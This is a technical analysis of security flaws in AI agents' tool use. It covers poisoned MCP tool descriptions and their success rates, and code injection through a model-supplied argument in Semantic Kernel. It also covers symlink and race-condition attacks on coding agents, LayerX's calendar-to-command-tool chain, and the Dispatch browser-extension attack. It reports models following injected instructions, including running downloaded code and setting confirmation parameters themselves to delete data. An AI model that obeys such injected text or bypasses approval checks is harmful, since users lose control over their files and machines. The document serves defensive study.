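The researchers tested the resulting tools on four models in ten simulated jobs, such as managing a portfolio. They gave each agent a fictional user's personal details and a rule in the system prompt against disclosing them. When the attacker knew the job and its usual tools, the agents called 81% to 95% of the malicious tools and supplied about the same share of the requested details. The rule evidently did little to stop the agents from filling in a tool's empty fields. The agents still finished at least 86% of their tasks, so the user would often have seen nothing wrong.

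The paper's summary gives only this range. When the attacker didn't know the job, the rate was 83% for Google's Gemma 3, 39% for Qwen 2.5 and 23% for GPT-4o-mini. The paper also calls defences in the prompt largely ineffective, which again holds mainly for the informed attacker. A system prompt warning to reject suspicious tools cut the uninformed attacker's rate from 83% to 61% on Gemma 3 and from 23% to 11% on GPT-4o-mini. Connecting the tools through MCP made little difference to the informed attacker, as expected, because the protocol delivers tool descriptions without vetting them.

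Much of the attack's success did not depend on the search. When a language model was just asked to write attractive metadata, agents already called 72% to 90% of the malicious tools in the informed setting. Honest developers also write descriptions to get models to choose their tools, so a scanner would have trouble telling malicious descriptions from honest ones. Restricting which plugins can be installed looks like the better defence, since the attack works only if the malicious tool is on the list the model chooses from.

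### The same poison in seven applications

A host application can add its own protection or remove some. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) report connecting seven applications to malicious test servers in November 2025. The applications were Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and Continue (both VS Code extensions), Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent), and Langflow (a visual builder for AI workflows). The servers' tool descriptions were written to make the model read private files, log the user's activity, show a link with a disguised destination, or download and run a script. A "partial" result means the attack went ahead with warnings or limits.

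| Application | Private files | Activity log | Disguised link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

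Much of the safety shown in this table came from the models. No application systematically scanned descriptions when a plugin registered its tools, and Huang and colleagues attribute four of the blocked script attacks to the model's refusal to download anything. An application protected this way could lose that protection if its user switches models. Claude Code and Gemini CLI happened to pass the link test because they run in a terminal, where the test's disguised link couldn't work.

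The application made a difference too. Claude Desktop and Claude Code both ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only Claude Desktop fully blocked the attempt to read private files. Cursor's result is harder to interpret because its default setting used several models, so the comparison can't separate the editor's faults from theirs. Cursor and Cline also ran the remote script only after an explicit instruction, so those two results are weaker evidence of what a description can do by itself. All seven applications have had a year of updates since, so the table can't show which one is the best to install today.

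### Newer models

The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones resist at least some injections far better. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several models. Anthropic reports that with the hosts' permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against its latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Automatic reviewers lowered both rates. The testers had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, which if anything should have made them more effective against newer Claude models.

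These attacks reached the models through the content they handled, such as web pages, and not through plugin descriptions. The InjecAgent attacks transferred badly in *MCPTox*, so the 0.09% rate here can't simply replace the 36.5% there. Someone would have to rerun the poisoned descriptions on current models to update that figure.

Newer models don't always resist malicious instructions better in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Plugin authors usually can't choose which model will read their tools' descriptions and results, so a tool that is safe only with the most resistant model will eventually run with another.

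## Intended tools with unintended arguments

A model that picks the right tool can still fill in the wrong arguments. If a user asks for Thursday's notes as a file, the model may correctly call `export_file` but give it the path of the script that the computer runs whenever the user opens a terminal. The path is a valid string, so the tool accepts it and overwrites the script with the notes.

### What a schema can't check

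An input schema can list the permitted values, set a maximum for a number or require text to match a pattern. These rules apply only to the value itself, but the danger usually lies in what the value refers to on a particular computer. A pattern can require every path to start with `Documents/`, but only a program that checks the disk can find out that `Documents/meeting.txt` is a link to a file somewhere else. Similarly, a search query that is harmless as plain text may become harmful when a program pastes it into a database command, and one extra option can turn a command that reads files into one that writes them.

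Even a true-or-false argument can be dangerous. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) analysed eight coding agents, left unnamed while the vendors worked on the reported problems. In one, each command from the model included a value for whether the user had to approve it. Injected text could make the model set this value to false, and the agent would then run the command without asking. No schema could have made the parameter narrower, and the developers' mistake was to let the model supply it at all.

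Developers can't assume that the model's provider has checked the call. When Lee and colleagues ran their tests, Anthropic's interface passed on calls to tools that weren't listed in the request, while OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's rejected them.

### A city name that ran as code

CVE-2026-26030, a flaw in the Python version of Semantic Kernel, shows that a single string argument can do a lot of damage. To demonstrate the flaw, Microsoft built an agent that finds hotels. Its search tool has one parameter, the city, so when a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model passes "Paris". The tool first discards hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest by how close they are in meaning to the request.

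The framework filtered hotels by city with a line of Python that compared each hotel's city with the model's value. It pasted the value between quotation marks and passed the line to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. If the value contained a quotation mark, the quoted text ended early and Python treated the rest as code, the same flaw that allows SQL injection in database queries. An attacker who could influence the value could therefore run commands on the agent's machine.

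The framework's developers had foreseen the danger and added three defences to `eval`. A validator accepted only a lambda, a function that consists of one expression. It also rejected any line that contained a name on a list of dangerous names. Python then ran the line with its built-in functions removed.

Microsoft's researchers got past all three safeguards. A valid lambda expression can still contain harmful code, and the list of blocked names lacked several that the researchers used. Removing the built-in functions didn't stop them, because code can reach equally powerful functions by following references from an ordinary object. The validator also didn't check for one way of writing a blocked name, though the researchers didn't need to use that gap.

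Adding the missing names to the blocklist would have stopped that attack. To stop all such attacks, the blocklist would need to cover every route from any Python object to any dangerous function, and nobody has a complete list of those routes. An allowlist is much easier to write here because a filter needs only a field, a value and a way to compare them.

The repaired version, 1.39.4, has four layers:

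- An allowlist of syntax permits comparisons, arithmetic, true-or-false logic and fixed values.
- An allowlist of functions limits what the expression can call.
- A blocklist covers attributes that lead from an object to its class and onwards.
- A restriction on names permits only the lambda's own parameter, so the expression can't mention anything else in the program.

The blocklist is now a backup defence, but a developer who read only the public notices could easily miss this. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) and Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030* both describe the linked patch as a block on dangerous attribute names, which is the one layer that repeats the original approach.

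These layers stop a filter from running arbitrary code, but they don't by themselves keep the model's value inside its quotation marks. The allowlist permits true-or-false logic, so a value that escaped could still make the filter accept every record. This hardly matters in a hotel search, but it would matter a great deal if the filter were keeping one customer's records from another. Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Spring AI and rates it as high severity. The code that translated filters for various databases did not properly escape keys and values, so a user's input could alter the query. The safest design never turns the value into code, and the hotel tool could do this by comparing two strings.

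An agent was exposed to the Semantic Kernel flaw only if an attacker could get text into its input and it used the search plugin with the In-Memory Vector Store in its default configuration. Any agent that reads outside content meets the first condition. The second is less common, since Microsoft describes the store as useful for prototypes and fast in-memory work. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 10 and advises against using the store in production. That advice is sound for servers, but developers often run prototypes on laptops that also hold their keys and logged-in accounts.

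In its March notice, Microsoft (2026) scored the flaw at 9.9 and knew of no attacks that had used it. The notice describes an affected program as one that lets users submit filter strings over a network. This is too narrow, because the attacker's text reaches the hotel agent's filter through the model, without anyone submitting a filter string.

Koi Security's *PromptJacking* describes the same fault in three extensions that Anthropic published for Claude Desktop. The extensions connected Claude to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes and had more than 350,000 downloads. The Chrome extension inserted a web address from the model into AppleScript, the Mac's automation language, without escaping it. AppleScript can run shell commands, so a malicious web page that Claude read while answering an ordinary question could take over the computer through the address it supplied. Anthropic rated the flaws'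 severity at 8.9 and finished fixing them in August 2025, eight weeks after the report, by escaping the values. Escaping works as long as the developer does it everywhere a value enters a script.

### Five gaps between a name and an object

In both of these cases, a program treated data as code. An argument can also cause harm without becoming code, if a check looks at a name and the action then affects something the check never examined. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) argues that this gap between name and object is behind many of the published attacks on coding agents, and finds it in five places.

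**Paths.** Wiz's *GhostApproval* made public an attack in July 2026 that used a symbolic link, a file that redirects whoever opens it. The link was in a downloaded project, looked like a settings file, and led to a sensitive file in the user's home folder. When the project's instructions asked the agent to edit the settings, six coding assistants, including Amazon Q Developer, Cursor and Claude Code, followed the link and wrote to the sensitive file. A year earlier, Lee and colleagues had found that most of the eight agents they tested mishandled links that led out of the project folder.

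Some of the six assistants asked the user first, but the dialog named the link, not the file it pointed to. In Claude Code, the model had written in its reasoning that the link pointed to a different file. Amazon, Cursor and Google treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replies that a user can't meaningfully approve an edit to a file the dialog doesn't name. Wiz has the better argument, since even a careful user couldn't have learned from that dialog which file would change. Anthropic later said that version 2.1.32 had introduced a warning about links before Wiz sent its report. This is hard to reconcile with Wiz's results, which list the later version 2.1.42 as affected. More recent versions do warn the user.

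The command `git diff` shows what has changed in a software project, so a developer might reasonably let an agent run it without asking. But git has an option that writes the output to a file, and a rule that checks only the first two words will allow that option. Git also accepts shortened spellings of its longer options, so a filter has to recognize those too. In one of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested, the check accepted any line that contained a permitted command, even if the command appeared only in a comment, which the computer ignores.

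**Repository configuration.** A git repository is a project folder with settings, some of which name programs for git to run. `git status` is meant only to list changed files, but exactly the same command can start an attacker's program in a repository that the attacker has prepared.

**Files handed to other tools.** The code editor VS Code can run a task as soon as the user opens a folder. If an agent writes a task file into the project, where it is allowed to work, the command in that file runs outside any sandbox around the agent when the user next opens the folder. Lee and colleagues found an agent that let the model overwrite the file listing the commands that started the agent's MCP servers.

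**Approvals.** An agent corrects a spelling mistake and asks the user for permission to commit the correction, which would record it in the project's history. The user agrees, but the agent adds another file to the prepared changes before committing them. The agent takes the action the user approved, but with different contents.

For all five, Commey proposes that the program first work out which object the request would affect, then decide about that object and act only on it. What it has to work out differs from case to case.

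| The request contains | The program first works out |
|---|---|
| A path | Which file lies at the end of all the links, and the number by which the operating system identifies it |
| A command with options | Which program file will run, and what each option does, including shortened ones |
| A repository folder | Which single repository git may use, with settings that start other programs switched off |
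| A new file for the project | Whether some other program would later run or obey it |
| An approval | Which request, file or prepared changes the user saw, and whether they are still the same |

The operating system can do most of the work of checking where a path leads. It can follow a symbolic link to its final target, but this helps less with a hard link, which gives one file two equally valid names. If a password file is also named `readme.txt`, following links from `readme.txt` won't reveal the other name. A program can still detect that the file has a second name, and Commey's design prompts the user before reading any such file.

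It is much harder to tell whether another program would follow instructions in a new file. The developer has to list all the programs that pick up files from a project folder and know how each recognizes them. Git, for example, recognizes a repository by the folder's contents, whatever the folder is called. This list is another blocklist, with the same weakness as the list of dangerous Python names. Commey acknowledges that it needs constant maintenance, and that no rule can determine whether a test or build script is safe when the agent edits it as part of its job and the user then runs it.

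### Changes between check and use

A program can resolve a path correctly and still write to the wrong file, because checking the path and opening it are separate steps. Suppose the notes program confirms that `exports` is an ordinary folder inside the user's documents. Before it opens the file, another process replaces `exports` with a link to the home folder. The program then opens the approved path and writes to a file in the home folder instead. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

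The interval may last a tiny fraction of a second, but an attacker can try repeatedly. An agent that is allowed to run scripts can start one that keeps swapping the folder in the background while the agent sends ordinary file requests to the host.

Checking the path a second time just before opening it shortens the interval but doesn't remove it. A better method is to stop using the path after the check. The program opens the documents folder and keeps the handle, a reference that stays attached to that folder even if someone renames it. From there it opens one level at a time and refuses any link. When it reaches the file, it compares the file's identifying number with the one it recorded during the check, and stops if they differ. To write, it creates a temporary file in the folder it has reached and renames it over the target. If an attacker has put a link there, the rename replaces the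 link instead of following it.

File path checks are easy to get wrong. An early version of Commey's prototype refused links only in the last part of a path, so it missed folders higher up that had been replaced with links. The corrected version checks every level and prevents the programs it starts from leaving background processes running. It still offers no guarantees about programs outside its control, such as an editor that the user has open on the same folder.

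Approvals make the interval far longer because people take seconds or minutes to answer a dialog, so an attacker doesn't need to be fast. In another of the prototype's flaws, the user approved reading a test certificate through a link, and a script then pointed the link at a file of passwords. The approval still matched because the wording of the request hadn't changed. Commey's solution resolves the request again when the agent uses the approval and compares the result with what the user saw. Each approval also works only once and expires after ten minutes. Kim and Kang dealt with a similar problem in which the plugin's code changed while a call was waiting.

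This protection also has a drawback. If the user corrects a typo in the file while the dialog is open, a strict comparison will cancel the approval, and the user will have to approve the call again. That seems a small annoyance for a high-effect tool, one that can run code, change files or send data out, but it would be pointless for a tool that only reads the calendar.

### What it costs to distrust every argument

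Microsoft tells developers to treat every parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled. Most calls involve no attacker, but the rule still helps because a wrong value from the model can do the same damage as a malicious one, and the same check stops both.

The rule creates work because every function that becomes a tool needs the kind of review that web developers give to a public form. Developers normally write internal functions for callers they trust, and leave out checks that would be a nuisance in their own code. The file-download helper in Semantic Kernel was tolerable while only a programmer could choose the path, but became a serious flaw when the model could choose it. A function may also be less useful after the review. If `export_file` can write to only one folder, a user who wants the notes on a memory stick has to move them by hand.

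Distrusting a value doesn't always mean restricting it, however, so the work involved is less than it first appears. The developer has to consider what the worst possible value could do. A bad date in `read_calendar` makes the tool return the wrong day. A bad query in `search_notes` makes the tool find the wrong notes, provided the program compares the query as plain text and never builds a command from it. Neither parameter needs much protection inside its own tool. Protection matters most for values that become code, a path, a command, a network address or a permission.

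For many of those, a narrower parameter can replace the free text:

- `export_file` can take the identifier of a note and a plain file name, while the program supplies the folder. If the user needs a choice of folders, the program can open its normal save dialog and give the tool access to whatever the user picks. This is close to the capability that Hardy wanted for the compiler at Tymshare, because the user's choice both identifies the place and grants permission to write there.
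- `run_script` can offer a fixed list of scripts, with the program itself storing where each one is. The model must then have no way to write to the folder that holds them, or a permitted name will sooner or later lead to different contents.
- A tool for tidying up a software project can take the name of a local branch and nothing else. When a user told Claude Code to "clean up old branches", a tool like this could not have deleted the copies on the team's server.

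Restricting arguments has much greater drawbacks when a tool is meant to accept free text. A coding agent has to write code, and a general tool for running shell commands accepts an entire language through a single parameter. A tool that runs Python likewise takes a complete program as its argument, so inspecting the argument cannot make it safe. Developers can add narrow tools for the most common jobs and disable the general one by default, but when they have to offer it, they need to limit what the running program can reach.

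Narrowing a parameter also doesn't ensure that the model picks the right value from the valid ones. The agent that a user told to "cancel my job" chose a job with a similar name, and that job's identifier would have passed any format check. The tool could look up who owns the job and refuse if it belongs to a colleague, but this doesn't help if the user has two jobs running, because only the user knows which one to cancel.

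## Chains of tools that are harmless one by one

A host application usually asks for permission one tool at a time. The user of the notes program lets the model read the calendar because that seems harmless, and lets it run scripts because the scripts are the user's own. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow a stranger's calendar invitation to start a script, which the program never asked the user to approve.

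### Counting the routes

Suppose the model has *m* tools that return text from outsiders and *k* high-effect tools. The model can follow the result of any reading tool with a call to any high-effect tool, so the number of direct routes from an outsider's text to a serious effect is

*m* × *k*

Four reading tools and three high-effect tools give 12 routes. Adding another high-effect tool creates four more routes, one for each reading tool, but the user who installs it sees only one new entry in a list and answers only one question about it.

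In the notes program, only `read_calendar` returns text from outsiders, while `export_file` and `run_script` are both high-effect, so there are two routes from outsiders' text to a high-effect tool. If the user starts saving web pages as notes, `search_notes` also returns outsiders' text, and the number of routes rises to four without any change to the program. Adding a plugin with one tool for reading mail and another for sending it would then raise the number to nine, since there would be three tools of each kind. One of the nine routes leads from an email to a script. Probably nobody has reviewed it, because the mail plugin's developer has never heard of `run_script` and the notes program's developer may never have seen the mail plugin.

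The count is rough. It leaves out longer routes, such as an invitation that makes the model search the private notes before it exports anything. It also counts every route equally, although a script can do far more damage than a file saved to a fixed folder.

Permissions for single tools can close all the routes if the host asks before every call to a high-effect tool. But the host will then also ask when the user has just typed "run my backup script". A user who tires of confirming their own requests will choose "always allow", which reopens every route to that tool. A rule about the pair of tools would be less annoying. The host would ask before running a script only if the model has read an invitation. To apply this rule, the host has to track what the model has read, which a list of permitted tools doesn't record.

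### A calendar entry and a command tool

In February 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, described a chain of this kind in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. Claude Desktop was connected to Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, a plugin that lets the model run commands on the computer. The user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and then "take care of it". One event, titled "Task Management", contained plainly worded instructions to download code from a given address and run it, and Claude did both. Anyone who could put such an event in the calendar could therefore run code with the user's permissions.

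LayerX says that a human assistant would have taken the request to be about scheduling conflicts. That is probably true, but people also put tasks in their calendars, and an assistant who found those two lines in an employer's calendar might have thought the employer wrote them as a reminder. Whether the event is a reminder or an attack depends on who wrote it.

According to LayerX, the underlying fault is that Claude Desktop had no fixed rule to stop text from a low-risk source from leading straight to a tool that can run anything, and that desktop extensions run without a sandbox. The calendar connection and Desktop Commander both worked as their developers intended, one returning an event and the other running a command, so someone who audited either of them alone would have found nothing wrong.

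LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. These figures are hard to interpret because LayerX doesn't say how many of those users had the pair of tools the attack needs. An extension that can only look things up won't run an attacker's code.

### Anthropic's reply and the score of 10

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw because it "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks the company undertakes to defend against, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic described Claude Desktop's support for MCP as a local development tool whose users choose which servers to run and what to permit. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has intentionally installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses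 “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez said that the user's configuration and the system's existing controls define the security boundary.

The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* reports that, according to LayerX, Anthropic also considered the behaviour consistent with a design that favours autonomy and cooperation between extensions. Anthropic didn't make that argument in its statements to the two magazines.

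Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* points out that Claude Desktop can't run code as first installed. For the attack to work, the user has to turn on the calendar connection and sign in to Google, install a command tool separately, grant permissions to both, and then ask Claude to act on the calendar events.

LayerX reports that no confirmation prompt appeared. According to Anthropic, the user must have switched prompts off beforehand, which LayerX doesn't mention. If so, the user had agreed to let Desktop Commander run without asking. LayerX itself holds that calendar data should reach such a tool automatically only if the user has given informed consent at least once. A general permission for Desktop Commander hardly meets that standard, since it doesn't mention the calendar.

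The phrase "local development tool" is the weakest part of Anthropic's reply, because the company introduced desktop extensions partly to make local servers accessible to non-technical users. A programmer might foresee what a calendar and a command tool can do together, but someone who installed both because they sounded useful probably won't. Anthropic also advised users to be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software. That advice helps against malicious plugins, but neither plugin in LayerX's test was malicious.

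LayerX wrote that the flaw had "earned" a 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale for rating severity. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX, told Infosecurity Magazine that he had assigned the score himself. For comparison, Geordie AI cites Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. It also scored 10, because an attacker could run code by sending a request, with no action by anyone else. The calendar attack starts only after the user asks Claude to act, so LayerX's term "zero-click" is an exaggeration, even if the user never opens the malicious event.

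Geordie AI would put the score between 7.6 and 8.0, which seems more reasonable, though it too sells security for AI agents. A single score doesn't suit this flaw because the severity depends on the user's setup. The event can't run anything unless a command tool is available, but if that tool never asks for approval, the attacker can reach everything the user can access.

Paz also told CSO Online that Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot had asked for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. This suggests that a working product can include such a permission requirement. But Eyal Arazi, LayerX's head of product strategy, noted that most vendors build their agents on browsers, which keep the agents away from the computer's files and commands. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of asking permission from the effect of having less access.

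### What has changed since February

Anthropic's published settings still work tool by tool. In its guide to connectors (plugins that link Claude to other services), Anthropic tells an organization's owners to mark each tool or category of tools as "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks* describes similar controls for companies that manage Claude Desktop on their employees' machines. Neither guide describes a setting for combinations of tools, such as one that blocks commands after the model has read the calendar. An organization can limit which desktop extensions its members install, but this limit is off until an owner turns it on.

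Users can reduce the number of routes by choosing which connectors are on in each conversation. Someone with four reading tools and three high-effect tools could switch on only two reading tools and one high-effect tool, which leaves two routes instead of 12. They have to remember what is switched on, though, because Claude can use a connected service without the user naming it.

Two newer rules in Cowork, the part of Claude Desktop meant for longer office tasks, come closer to what LayerX wanted. Anthropic says a tool marked as needing a person's approval can trigger a prompt on every call, even if the user chose to always allow it. If Desktop Commander were marked this way, LayerX's attack would now stop at that prompt.

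The other rule deals with an actual chain. A Cowork task may write files to a folder where Claude Code later starts work. Claude Code would normally load settings from that folder, such as permission rules and plugins, but the Cowork task could have changed them. So when Dispatch, an agent within Cowork, starts a coding task in such a folder, Claude Code ignores those settings. Both steps remain possible, but files written in the first can no longer loosen the rules for the second. This is a good model for other pairs of tools, although someone has to identify each pair.

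The models have also changed, and the newest ones follow far fewer injected instructions in tests. LayerX's calendar event may be harder to resist than most injections, because the user had asked Claude to act on what was in the calendar. The attack would have to be rerun with current models to find out how often it still works.

### A web page that reached a local service

The routes counted so far use only tools that the host offers to the model, but the model may also be able to reach other programs on the same computer. In June 2026 Microsoft published an example, named AutoJack, that involved AutoGen Studio, a prototype that developers use to build and test agents. AutoGen Studio runs as a small web service on the developer's machine, and one part of it started MCP servers on request.

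That part of the service accepted requests only from the same machine, which kept out a malicious site open in the developer's ordinary browser. But an agent that browses the web from the developer's machine opens pages in its own browser, and the service treated requests from that browser as local. It also skipped the login check for these requests and started whatever program they named. When Microsoft's researchers built an agent that summarizes web pages and gave it the address of a hostile page, Calculator opened on the desktop.

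The model only opened a page that the user had asked it to summarize. A script on the page then connected to the AutoGen Studio service and gave it the name of a program to run. An approval prompt before the call would have shown only a web address, and even a model that never followed injected instructions would have opened the page. The fix therefore had to be in the service, where AutoGen Studio's maintainers restored the login check and stopped the service from accepting the program's name from the connecting page.

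Few people can have been exposed, because the affected code was never released on PyPI, the index from which Python users normally install packages. It reached only developers who built the program from its main branch before the fix. But the same setup could easily occur elsewhere, because developers' machines often run databases and debugging services that trust any local caller. These services belong in *k* although they appear in no list of tools. Microsoft advises developers to require a login even for local services and to run the browsing agent under a separate account or in a container.

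### Instructions in the user's name

Dispatch also lets people send tasks from their phones to Claude Desktop. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* warns that this creates a chain from the phone to real actions on the computer. It advises users to consider what the agents could do, "not just what you intend them to do".

In November 2026, Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that Dispatch took instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on the claude.ai website as well as from the phone. A browser extension that could run scripts on that site could therefore give the desktop agent orders as if the user had typed them. In the test, a script asked Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, but installed it after the script sent a reassuring message in the user's name. The package then opened Calculator.

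In LayerX's attack, the instructions came from the calendar, so a host that tracked the origin of text could have treated them as untrusted. But Dispatch received the extension's messages through the user's own account, so the same host would have labelled them as the user's. Claude asked for approval, but the prompts appeared on a web page that the extension controlled, and its script clicked "Allow". Anthropic has Dispatch refuse a request that gets no answer within ten minutes, which protects a user who is away from the screen, but not if a script answers first. A prompt in the desktop program itself would have been much harder for a browser extension to reach.

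The attack works only if the user has such an extension, is signed in to both the website and Claude Desktop, and has Dispatch turned on, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). An attacker could also take over a legitimate extension through an update or a flaw.

The researchers ran the test on one computer. They say an extension on a home computer could also reach a work laptop signed in to the same account, but they didn't demonstrate this, and they report no real attacks. Weizman acknowledges that an extension with this much access can already steal information and act through the user's logged-in accounts. Dispatch also gave it a way to run commands on the computer.

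Anthropic accepted the report as valid in May and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. The researchers say Anthropic told them in October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November, The Hacker News found that Dispatch was closed to new users but some existing subscribers could keep using it. In early December, Anthropic's documentation still included instructions for Dispatch and didn't mention a retirement. Weizman argues that two other features, remote control of Claude Code and Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, but hasn't published a test of either.

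### What free combination is worth

Some people who accept LayerX's findings think there is nothing to repair. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, told CSO Online that nobody can fix agents' ability to chain actions together, because agents are designed to do that. He would leave the problem to the companies that deploy agents, which can control the extensions their staff install. His argument has some merit. To save the notes for Thursday's meeting, a notes program may have to read the calendar, search the notes and write a file, which it couldn't do if it allowed only one tool per request.

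Geordie AI sees a problem with each of three possible fixes. Switching off chaining would remove the main benefit of an agent, separating the tools' privileges would break legitimate work, and no defence against prompt injection is reliable. But Geordie AI also recommends requiring a person to explicitly authorize any code execution, which would have stopped LayerX's attack and still let the agent chain its tools. Rock Lambros, the head of another security firm, also blamed the lack of a confirmation step. He added that Anthropic could not credibly present the risk as unavoidable with agents, because it had already built a sandbox for Claude Code.

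How much a restriction hinders users depends on which combinations of tools it blocks. Anthropic suggests using Dispatch to search Slack messages and email for a briefing document, to summarize a spreadsheet, or to build a presentation from files in Google Drive. All of these tasks combine tools, and some involve reading text that outsiders may have written, but they end in a document, so a tool limited to writing documents would be enough. If the host asked for confirmation only when outside text was about to lead to a command, people who use an assistant for such work would seldom be asked.

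A coding agent is a harder case because its normal work lets outside text influence the commands it runs. To fix a reported bug, it reads a stranger's description of the problem and then runs code to reproduce it. Asking the user to confirm every such step would make the agent tiresome to use, so the developer would do better to limit what the commands can access.

In The Decoder, Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro cites a stricter rule, that an agent should have no more than two of four capabilities at a time: communicating with the outside, access to sensitive data, processing untrusted content, and long-term storage. The notes program breaks this rule on an ordinary request when it reads invitations, searches private notes and saves a file. Running code isn't one of the four, but a command can read private files, store data and send it out, so developers have to count a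 command tool under several of them. Schneider doesn't object to people exceeding the limit if they do it knowingly and keep the risk under control, but criticizes the many who connect everything without thinking about it.

For the notes program, a milder rule would provide most of the protection. The developer could withhold `run_script` from any conversation in which the model has read the calendar. This removes one of the two original routes, the one that can run code, and a user who wants to run a script can ask for it in a new conversation.

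The rule works only if a new conversation starts without the old text. According to Anthropic, Dispatch has a single thread that never resets and keeps the context of earlier tasks, so an invitation that Claude reads on Monday could still affect a command on Friday.

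## Allow rules, approval prompts and automatic reviewers

A tool call can do something the user doesn't want even if the developer meant to offer the tool and the program has checked the call's arguments. For example, a model might run a script because a stranger's calendar invitation contained instructions to run it. Before the dispatcher runs a call, the host application can decide whether to block it by comparing it with fixed rules, asking the user, or having a second model review it.

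### The order of the checks

When the model calls `run_script`, the host first looks for a matching rule written by the user or an administrator. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule brings up an approval prompt, and an allow rule lets the call run without one. If no rule matches, the host may automatically approve low-risk calls, such as a search of the notes. It sends the rest to the user or a reviewing model.

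Products apply these rules in different orders. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Docker's *Permissions* describes agent software that checks allow rules before ask rules. If a user allows every `git` command but wants to approve each `git push`, which sends changes to a server, Claude Code would ask before the push, while Docker's software would match the allow rule first and push without asking. Both products check deny rules first, so a deny rule is the best way to block an action that must never happen. In Claude Code, deny rules apply even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

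The host enforces these rules whatever the model has read. A sentence in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, affects only what the model tries to do. Developers still write security rules there, many of which have no equivalent in the permission settings. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) gives the example "never commit secrets". A permission pattern can match a command or a path, but it doesn't inspect the file's contents. Built-in controls could cover 16.6% of the written rules in the paper's collection, according to an automatic classifier, and a comparison with human labels showed that even this estimate was too high.

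### Four hints about each tool

To approve low-risk calls automatically, the host has to identify low-risk tools. Since March 2025, MCP has let a plugin attach up to four optional annotations to each tool.

| Annotation | What it states | Value if missing | What a host can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the approval prompt if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning |
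| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after an error if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True | Treat its results as possibly hostile |

By default, the host should assume that a tool without annotations changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside systems. The developer of `search_notes` could declare it read-only, and a host could then run it without a prompt.

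A dishonest developer could declare the same about a tool that deletes files. The plugin supplies its own annotations, as it does its tool descriptions, and the protocol doesn't check them against the code. The specification therefore requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol recounts that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a host could use a flag it couldn't trust. The specification leaves that to each host. A company that runs both the host and the server can reasonably skip prompts based on its own annotations. With an unknown plugin, a host can rely only on annotations that warn of danger, since an attacker gains little by marking a harmless tool as destructive. In practice, most hosts trust any plugin the user has installed.

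Annotations also describe one tool at a time, so they can't mark a dangerous combination such as the calendar and command tools in LayerX's attack.

### When the plugin and the host each leave it to the other

A plugin can also ask the user for confirmation by sending a question through the host, a feature MCP calls elicitation. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) measured how often either the plugin or the host asks before a destructive call. Yao, Yang and colleagues read the code of 1,000 projects from MCP's official registry and of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits.

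The researchers estimate that 90% of the destructive tools in the registry have no confirmation step of their own. They also found 168 tools that request confirmation by default, but 130 of these can still run if the host doesn't pass the request on to the user. Thirty run without any confirmation, and the other 100 accept a parameter such as `confirm=true` instead of the user's answer, which the model can set itself. In a test with five low-cost models, the researchers planted an instruction to delete a note but didn't mention the parameter. The models attempted the deletion 169 times and succeeded 127 times, each time by setting the parameter themselves.

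Of the 41 hosts and kits, 32 run an ordinary plugin call without an approval step by default: all 16 developer kits and 16 of the 25 finished applications. Some plugin authors say they expect the host to show an approval prompt, and the kit makers let application developers decide whether to require approval.

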